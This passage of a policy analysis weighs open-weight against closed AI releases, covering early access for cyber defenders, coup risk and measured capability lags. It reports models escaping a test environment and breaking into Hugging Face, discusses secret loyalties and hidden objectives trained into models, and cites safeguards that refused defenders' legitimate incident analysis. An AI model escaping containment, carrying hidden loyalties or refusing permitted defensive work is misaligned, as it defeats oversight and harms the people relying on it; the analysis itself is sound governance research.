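The number of steps is only part of the explanation, because with GPT-4o the defender has more steps and still ships more than four weeks before the exploit is ready. The attacker's advantage with Mythos Preview comes largely from the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit, which is 0.26, up from 0.14 with Opus 4.6.

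The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Landolt and colleagues then tested four successive pairs of models, drawing 150 random sets of capability estimates for each pair. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the pair. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners first.

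These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody has measured the weekly chances. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated them from test results and developers' reports, playing the roles of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who both also worked on the game. They report that the method's estimates agree with human panels on most quantities and correlate at 0.91 to 0.98 with known answers.

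That is a good reason to try the method, but there are no known answers for how often an AI model completes a patch test in a given week. The five experts also share GPT-5.1's knowledge and mistakes, so if it overestimates how well AI tests patches, all five probably will too, and random draws around their average will not reveal the error. Patch testing is one of the two estimates that affect the defender's welfare most.

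The rules of the game also favour early release to the defender. The attacker cannot steal the new model or find a substitute. A 48-week head start delays the developer exactly as much as withholding the model from everyone, and it leaves the defender better equipped, so complete withholding is unlikely to be the best option. Immediate public release is the stronger alternative, and how it compares with a head start depends on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues could not observe this cost, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. In their main example, early release still comes out ahead at every cost they examined.

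The idea that a lead helps defenders is therefore more credible than the percentages or the number of weeks. Commey's formula also includes a risk that the game omits. At the baseline rates, a 24-week head start gives defenders about a 58% chance of having protection in place in time. The head start also ends if a rival publishes an equally good model. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week head start, about five and a half months, could therefore outlast that lag.

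### Why developers that are behind publish

In the models so far, the developer chooses on behalf of society, or at least with defenders in mind. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) instead models a research race in which each developer cares only about its lead over its strongest rival. A developer that publishes gains the free improvements and easier recruitment that Seger and colleagues noted, but its rivals can build on what it publishes. It therefore publishes only if it gains at least as much as its strongest rival does.

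In a hypothetical race, the leader has 100 points, a second developer has 80, and publishing earns a developer 5 points. If the second developer publishes, the leader learns little and gains 2 points, so its 20-point lead shrinks by 3. If the leader publishes, the second developer gains 12 points and the lead shrinks by 7. The second developer therefore publishes, and the leader stays closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues also allow partial openness, such as publishing weights without the training code. They prove that this version of the race always has a stable outcome, in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. An economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) implies that a firm has more reason to stay closed when its lead over open alternatives is larger. A firm with a large lead may also benefit from slowing down the open-source community.

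If these formal models are right, the supply of near-frontier releases depends on how close the race is. When one developer is far ahead, which is when people most need a check on it, that developer has the least reason to publish, and other developers can publish only less capable AI models.

Free models might still make the leader less eager to race. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* presents a simple model in which a company earns money only for being better than the best free AI. If a stronger free AI is on its way, an expensive upgrade earns less. Lower earnings would do little to restrain a government that wants military superiority and does not depend on sales.

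### The cost of exclusive access

The formal models only conditionally support the second premise, that near-frontier releases carry the most misuse risk. In these models, the danger depends on whether defenders or adversaries are ready first. Releasing an AI model to everyone at once can do much more harm than releasing it publicly 24 weeks after defenders get it. But if adversaries already have substitutes and defenders do not, withholding the model can increase the harm. Misuse risk is therefore not necessarily highest when the capability gap between closed and open-weight models is smallest.

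These analyses barely address the first premise, that openness checks power only near the frontier, because none of them calculates how far a release restrains the developer. Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer does no direct harm and leave competition between developers to future work. Mladenovic and colleagues define social welfare as total scientific progress, with no term for misuse or concentrated power. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside military instability and the benefits of civilian control over science. Toner says her argument does not apply to policies aimed at the frontier, which include policies on who leads. Bostrom considers the chance that a small group captures the future but offers no formula for weighing it against misuse.

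The omission matters most for early release to defenders, because this policy reduces misuse by giving a few organisations exclusive access. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, says the lag between closed and open models could give defenders time, but that the difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions on Mythos are excessive and will probably harm security in the long run.

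Withholding a model from everyone outside the company concentrates access even more. In Landolt and colleagues' game, this leaves both attacker and defender with the old model, but the developer can still use the new one. Lawfare similarly warns that rules focused on public deployment don't cover serious risks from companies' internal use of their models.

Landolt and colleagues' game leaves out the risk that the developer or its partners will abuse their advantage, but could easily include it. The developer already loses a fixed amount for each week that it keeps the model from the attacker. A regulator acting for society would add each week's expected harm from abuse to that amount, which would make the best head start shorter. A fixed weekly harm is probably too simple, though, because the harm should grow with the capability gap and with what the model can do. For example, 24 weeks of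 exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws would carry far less expected harm than 24 weeks with one that could replace a government's workforce.

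## What a trailing model can and cannot do against a leading developer or state

A published model can restrain a company that wants to overcharge its customers if the model is good enough for their work, but to help the opponents of a president who wants to cancel elections, it must be nearly as good as the model the president uses.

### Market power and the power to seize a state

*Market power* lets a company raise prices, choose its customers and set their terms. Even enormous market power can leave courts, elections and armies intact. To seize a state, a group must control armed force and get nearly everyone else to cooperate, or at least do nothing.

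Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained how military coups succeed in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters with a tenth of the army can succeed if they capture the radio stations and convince the other nine-tenths that everybody else has already joined. A head of state who dismantles checks and balances from within usually spends years manoeuvring against opponents. Davidson thinks such a leader would gain a big strategic advantage by controlling very powerful AI and denying opponents anything similar.

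The two kinds of power can merge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) mentions the possibility that a company keeps a monopoly on advanced AI, grows faster than the rest of the economy and eventually buys control of most of a country's resources legally. Price competition would help prevent this, but it would do little against a coup carried out in a couple of days.

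Open weights might limit power by six routes. Nobody has measured how large a gap each one tolerates, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Route | What the open-weight model must be able to do | Tolerable gap | Use against a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | The customer's task | Large for routine work, small for the most valuable work | Indirect |
| Access that nobody can cut off | Essential work | Very large | Small, and rulers benefit too |
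| Defence against a stronger attacker | Find the attacker's openings first | Small | High if the gap is small |
| Outside research and audit | Stand in for closed models in research, or help to expose what they hide | Moderate for research, small for audits | High for audits |
| Public awareness | Show an ability before anyone can use it to take power | Moderate | Indirect |
| A base for rivals | Save rivals most of the cost of catching up | Small | High if rivals also have chips |

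### Prices and guaranteed access

A closed provider can charge no more than roughly the cost of the best open alternative plus whatever the customer gains from the better model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this limit holds even if no customer switches, because a believable threat to leave is enough. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese prices since early 2025, including for customers who never moved to it.

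A leading developer can still charge much more than a trailing competitor for valuable work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. If the programmer's own time costs $100 an hour, the American model is worth the extra money if it saves about six more minutes per hour of work than DeepSeek does. Usage data from the model marketplace OpenRouter are consistent with this. *State of AI* (2026) found that demand there responds only weakly to price, and that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of cheaper work.

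A trailing open-weight model can hold down the price of capabilities the frontier had a year ago, but the leading company can still charge what it likes for those only its newest model has. The lower prices on older capabilities are still worth a lot to customers. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson warns that without open weights, a few companies could take most of the value customers now get above what they pay. He adds that this fear may prove unwarranted, since faster hardware could make a "good enough" model easier to train.

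Guaranteed access is the benefit that depends least on keeping up with the frontier. A downloaded model keeps working however far the frontier moves, provided its owner has chips and electricity. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports the technology industry's argument that a small number of closed models are single points of failure. A tax office that runs a three-year-old model on its own machines avoids that danger, because it can keep processing returns if a foreign provider or government cuts the country off. It gains no protection, however, against anyone who has a much better model.

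Rulers can also use a model that nobody can switch off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks, with no usage policy to negotiate. A closed developer can refuse to let its model sort through citizens' private messages, but a government that has downloaded the weights does not need permission. Sorting messages probably takes less ability than defeating a state's best hackers, so a trailing model may be good enough to help a government repress its citizens but too weak to help them resist.

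### Defence and audit

When an attacker is looking for unknown flaws, defenders need a model nearly as capable as the attacker's. A defender with an older model can repair the flaws that model finds, but an attacker with a stronger one will use the flaws it missed. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both warn of a coup carried out by hacking into automated weapons. Such a coup would depend on the attacker having this advantage.

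A trailing model can be good enough for other defensive work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines, which kept the stolen passwords from being sent outside the company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

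The episode is good evidence that refusals can hamper defenders. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* extends this point to people trying to patch other companies' software. The episode is weaker evidence that a trailing model can match a stronger attacker, because the analysis began after the break-in. A closed provider could also have solved the refusal problem by giving verified investigators a version that refuses less.

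Researchers can also study how AI models work on a model that is moderately behind the leading ones, because a method developed on last year's model may well transfer to this year's. Brookings stresses that anyone can examine an open system, while only insiders see the workings of a closed one. But an auditor who wants to know whether a company's best model has a hidden purpose needs access to that model, and publishing a different one does not provide it.

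Forethought worries especially about *secret loyalties*, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for one person. A chief executive could have such a loyalty trained into one generation of models and tell them to pass it on to the next, until the armed forces buy a system that contains it. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors searched for a hidden objective trained into a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data, so even a published model may be hard to audit.

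Auditors also need good AI. If the company's models are much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' models are at finding one, Forethought expects the audit to fail. Several developers of similar strength could check each other's systems, but this would be impossible if one developer had a long lead.

### Public awareness and a base for rivals

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if the best models stay inside companies, the public and policymakers cannot try them, so the range of policies that people take seriously does not shift. He therefore expects less regulation, and a bigger shock when the models are finally released.

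The public can learn from closed models too, since anyone with a subscription can see what they do. Open weights also let people test a model without its developer's permission, including for abilities the developer would rather not discuss. An open model's lag matters less for informing the public than the time left to act. If an ability becomes useful in a coup three years after it first appears, and a legislature needs eighteen months to pass a law, an open-weight model that shows the ability a year late still leaves six months to spare.

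Awareness might also help during a coup. Forethought suggests that plotters could use AI to break into military communications and make their victory look inevitable. Officers who know how well a current model can imitate their general would have a reason to call someone and check an order before obeying it.

Rivals need resources as well as awareness to compete with the leader. Konwinski wants an open research commons that can compete at the frontier, and says it would need frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models and top talent. A near-frontier release supplies the models. If the release trails the frontier, rivals have to do much of the remaining development themselves while the leader keeps improving.

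Forethought cites figures for the pattern that Pilz and colleagues describe. The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for any fixed level of performance falls threefold, so poorer groups can often reproduce a frontier ability one or two years later. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicted that closed models would advance during 2026 in directions that open ones were unlikely to follow. Forethought mentions that the leader may also fight back by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

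There are also reasons to expect more leading developers. Forethought notes that more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and that DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. But it considers these reasons weaker overall than the pressures towards fewer developers.

### Exclusive access and who should have which ability

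Forethought's April 2025 report describes three ways AI could let a very small group take over even an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. All three require AI far more capable than the models that existed when the report was published.

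Forethought argues that if everyone had such abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But access may narrow in two ways. The number of leading developers could shrink as costs rise or if a government merges them into one project. Within each developer, fewer people may be able to use the best models. A company might withhold a dangerous ability even from most of its staff, while the chief executive demands unrestricted use on grounds of productivity. Once AI does the research, the company may no longer need the researchers who would otherwise have access and might object.

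Forethought does not recommend making every ability public, even though that would be the best way to prevent exclusive access, because some abilities are dangerous in themselves. It sets out a matrix of *coup risk* and *proliferation risk*, the danger that terrorists or foreign adversaries obtain an ability. Both risks depend on who can use the ability. Giving access to a single actor creates a very high coup risk, and Forethought strongly advises against it. Letting nobody use an ability can also fail, because if one person gets past the safeguards, that person has exclusive access.

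Forethought's advice therefore differs by ability:

- **Strategy** should usually be available to everyone, since it is widely useful and nobody should have a monopoly on good political advice. If public access would do harm, company staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it.
- **Cyber** abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, above all those of the military and the AI developers themselves. Several parties should watch those defenders, in case one of them quietly exploits a flaw instead of fixing it. Wider access can follow.
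- **Military** research abilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing their development and use.
- **AI research** abilities should be available to employees and auditors, so that nobody can build in a loyalty that others are unable to detect.

This advice is easier to follow with a closed model than with an open one. A general-purpose model holds all its abilities in one set of weights. A company that hosts the model can let it answer questions about strategy but have it refuse to write attack code, and can lift that refusal for a power station's security team. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusal with a little fine-tuning. Unless developers learn to leave dangerous skills out of a model, they cannot publish one with superhuman strategic ability without also publishing any dangerous skills it has learned.

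### Sharing with several trusted parties

Suppose a developer gives its best model, on the day it is ready, to the army's cyber command, a technical office of the legislature, an independent auditor and two allied governments. These five holders would not trail the developer at all, though the public could still be a year behind.

If a developer shares its model only with selected parties such as the army and an auditor, the army can repair the flaws that the developer's leaders might have used against it, and the auditor has tools as good as the ones that might have hidden a secret loyalty. Extortion gangs don't get access. A check on power requires a small gap in capability between the would-be ruler and the people able to resist, whereas misuse depends on what anyone can obtain. Selective sharing can close that gap without also giving the model to people who would misuse it, as public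 release does.

The obvious objection is that whoever chooses the trusted parties has power. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected defenders before any wider release, has already drawn this criticism. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the programme a useful precedent but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who may prepare against state-scale threats. Another post, *The coup that arrived early*, describes Glasswing as exactly the exclusive access that Forethought warned about, but grants that Anthropic's decisions are defensible.

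That goes too far, because partners with different interests can watch each other in a way that a chief executive's inner circle cannot. But the worry about who controls the list is sound. Governments can limit the list too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos.

Whether one person can shut out all the holders at once matters more than how many holders there are, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a would-be ruler has a 30% chance of capturing each of the five holders, by bribery, threats or appointing a friend to run it. If these chances are independent, the chance of capturing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that one person can shut out all five at once, because the model runs on the developer's servers or because the president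 can order the company to stop. The total risk is then just over 10%, and adding more holders hardly changes it.

Holders who keep their own copies of the weights, and have chips to run them on, are much harder to shut out, but spreading copies also makes theft more likely. If each holder has a 1% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred. This kind of sharing therefore suits a handful of well-guarded institutions that do not answer to the same person, but it could not protect every hospital.

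Forethought suggests several ways to make exclusion harder. Contracts between companies and governments could give both sides a veto over dangerous projects. Legislatures, courts and allied nations could share oversight, and armed forces could buy their AI from several developers. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. But the leader would have to do so in view of other powerful people with reasons to resist, and Forethought thinks many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

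Public release has the advantage that nobody can revoke it. If a government turns authoritarian two years after a release, it might well dismiss the auditors, but it cannot take the model back from everyone who has a copy. However, a government that already controls the developer can prevent the release. Open weights therefore protect better against people who seize control later than against people who have it when the model is finished. Even then, the published copies may be two years old by the time they are needed.

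### Computing power

Even releasing the weights of a frontier model leaves some inequalities in place, most basically in computing power for *inference*, which means running a trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a model in high demand needs thousands of specialised chips to serve thousands of users. The developer with the most chips can therefore run the most copies, as Pilz and colleagues noted.

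It can also make each copy cleverer. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer or try a problem repeatedly, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the extra computing can cost as much as a small training run. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

Using 100 times as much compute on each answer improves a model's results about as much as using 25 times as much compute to train it. Two groups with identical weights can therefore get results that differ as much as those of two model generations.

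Ord concludes that if most further progress comes from heavier inference, open weights will become less useful to their users and less dangerous in the wrong hands. This gives some support to the idea that the benefit and the danger rise and fall together, but they may not fall equally. A gang needs to break into only one badly protected company and can spend its whole budget there, while the people resisting a government may have to protect thousands of systems.

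The best reply is that outsiders can concentrate their resources too. In Ord's example, a model given 10,000 times the usual computing power on a few important tasks performs as though it had about a thousand times the training. If a trailing model has that much room for improvement, a defence ministry could use it only to check the software of its missile systems. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping long before that point, although developers have been raising the limit quickly. The leader can also concentrate its chips, so the tactic works best when the leader does not know which systems the defenders have chosen.

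Heavy inference also slows the leader down. If a new model needs 100 times as much computing per task, its owner can at first run it on only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. A would-be dictator could not use them to replace the civil service overnight.

### Models that never leave the company

A published model can at best match the closed models that outsiders know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines *internal deployment*, in which a developer keeps a system for its own use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished its speech system, Voice Engine, in late 2022 but didn't open it to the public until early 2024.

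A lag measured from public release understates how far behind outsiders are if the developer was already using the model internally. Suppose that an open-weight model appears four months after the public release of its closed equivalent, which the developer had already been using for six months. Outsiders are then ten months behind the developer. At the worked example's 20 points a year, the gap is 16.7 points rather than 6.7, so the open-weight model fails as a check even though it seemed to work when the lag was measured from release.

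Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their models for themselves. The scarcest workers in an AI company are its researchers, and a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Releasing it would also give competitors the same help. An advance made through better software requires no new data centre, so outsiders might see no sign of it. Most AI regulation would not reveal it either, because the main obligations begin when a company releases a system externally, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

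Open weights partly address this problem, because a free competitor reduces what a company can earn by withholding a finished product, so the company may release it sooner. But this pressure depends on the company wanting revenue from customers, and it weakens when internal use becomes more profitable than sales. Disclosure addresses the problem more directly. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what an internal system can do before they start using it, and that they limit which employees have access. They also found that several existing and proposed American laws define "deploying" an AI system broadly enough to cover internal use. A legislature can require such disclosure whether or not anyone publishes weights.

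### Chips, data and customers

In a working paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that "open" AI doesn't change who has control. Open-source software spread power because anyone with a laptop could write and run it. They argue that AI systems depend on "specialized and costly resources", and that a handful of big technology companies control most of these. Someone who downloads a model may still have to rent chips from one of those companies and reach customers through another's app store or office software.

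Stock market reactions seem consistent with this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* concludes that open-weight competition puts pressure mainly on the model itself, and much less on distribution, private data and customer relationships. Some of the strongest supporters of open weights also profit from layers other than the model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi observes that the chipmaker Nvidia gains when many developers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Open weights could then concentrate power in Nvidia even as they spread it among AI developers.

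The objection shows that open weights are not enough to spread power, not that they do nothing. If one company controlled both the chips and the only good model, its rivals would lack both, and publishing the model's weights would give them one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* also warns that a company that earns most of its money from its models could see its margins shrink before it builds up other strengths, and that today's protected layers may not stay protected. Customers and app stores hardly matter for resisting a coup. Chips do, and a government worried about its AI suppliers can buy its own.

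### When AI speeds up AI research

All these tolerances become tighter if AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI. Stix and colleagues suppose that algorithms now become three times as efficient every year. If AI systems doing the research raise that to nine times, a year's progress at the old rate takes six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. In the worked example, a model four months behind the frontier was a working check when the frontier advanced 20 points a year, but not when it advanced 40.

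The acceleration could be much greater. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone brings three years of progress, at the earlier pace, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. It compares a four-month lead at that point to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Three years of progress is 60 points in the worked example. If the frontier gains those 60 points in four months, and open-weight models check power only when they are within 10 points of it, the longest lag that still provides a check falls from six months to about 20 days.

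The lag might also change. If the best research AI stays inside the company that built it, everyone else keeps progressing at the old speed and falls further behind. If the company publishes it, others can speed up too, but only as far as their chips allow.

If a model were released within 20 days and defenders still needed nine months to prepare, they would be exposed for more than eight months, unless AI sped up their work as much as it had sped up research. The original claim is most nearly right in this case, because only a very dangerous release could restrain the leader. Selective sharing could begin on the first day without exposing anyone to criminals, but the trusted parties would already need their contracts, chips and security in place. Forethought wants that preparation to start before any AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

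## Measurements of how far open models trail

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Researchers mostly agree on which models are best, but they use different tests and different rules for when an open-weight model has caught up.

### Turning test scores into months

The simplest method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This lag is the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched. Nobody knows yet how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

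A single test covers few skills, and it stops distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers therefore combine tests, using a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

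p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

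### The lag on Epoch AI's index

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since 2023 (rounded to three in its headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over that period. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

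The May 2026 figures, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, cover only January to May. The interval for the gap is narrower, at 7 to 11 points. The lag seems to have grown slightly, but four months is well within the October interval, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 could count as its equal. If an open-weight model must score higher than the closed one, the average lag rises to six months.

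The stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, about 13 points a year, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points.

### Why other tests give a longer lag

A 2026 comparison of 17 tests used the clock method and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Almost all the data came from Epoch AI's own collection, so the comparison disagrees with the index because it chose tests and counted the lag differently, rather than because the results differed.

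CAISI found the same pattern in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had picked before seeing any results, V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics competition, public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
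| Graduate-level science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Chinese developers have an incentive to do this because they want to appear to be right behind the leaders, but that it would be wrong to credit their results to this alone. The difficulty of the tests also matters. All three models score close to full marks on the two public tests in the table, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. V4 also did badly on a hard set of hacking exercises drawn from a university's training website, with an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5.

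Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4 itself on rented chips and checked for such errors by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, so faulty set-ups are unlikely to explain the eight-month lag it measured.

CAISI's scale can also be used to express the eight-month gap as a difference in success rates. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

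### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills with short exercises and with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, on the short exercises. On a range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the lag in hacking shrank while the lag on other measures held steady or grew.

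Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate hacking index. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but its estimate of the gap is close to those of AISI and Epoch AI.

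### The best open-weight models of late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier on general tests than most people expected. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, but K3 appeared in July 2026, about a month after Fable 5. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Moonshot's own 35 tests, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

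K3 was much further behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's cyber range, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws.

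Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Such rankings depend on the settings, because the same model scores very differently when allowed to reason for longer. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched a June 2026 Anthropic model on three new cyber ranges. AISI concluded that open models' lag had "broadly held" while the hacking skills available to everyone had improved.

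The table collects the results for individual models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ran the tests of agents' work, which include programming and online research.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The developer's own | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government's, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | Agents' work | Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
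| GLM-5.2 | Agents' work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | Closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Closed developers have since released more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on the ECI, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI reported eight days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

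A rough calculation suggests how far ahead these two are. If open-weight models were still six months behind in November, the best of them scored about 159 points, level with the frontier in early May. The gap would be 15 points, nearly double the spring average. It would have grown, even with the same lag in months, because the frontier sped up from about 13 points a year until April to about 27 points a year between April and November. The faster rate relies on a single record-breaking model, so it may not last.

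### Faster catching up and a growing gap

SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which began the current era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues say the time has halved with each era.

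Open-weight models may reach each era's starting line sooner without the lag shrinking, because the leaders have moved on by then. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. It is also easy to read too much into a trend drawn from three eras. The method does show that the lag on any given date depends on how recently closed developers invented a new kind of model. They jump ahead when they do, and others close in once they have worked out how to copy it.

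### What the figures leave out

All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they exclude any earlier internal use. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Open developers hold models back too, but usually for less time. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within weeks of announcing it.

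Average scores are also a poor measure of reliability. Lambert finds that open-weight models perform worse on long documents and that users have to restart them mid-task more often. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 may score higher on their own tests. On AISI's cyber range, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

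Unreliability probably hurts defenders more than attackers. A criminal can try an attack ten times and needs only one success, provided the failures don't raise an alarm, but one good result in ten isn't enough for a company that relies on the same model to find security holes in its network.

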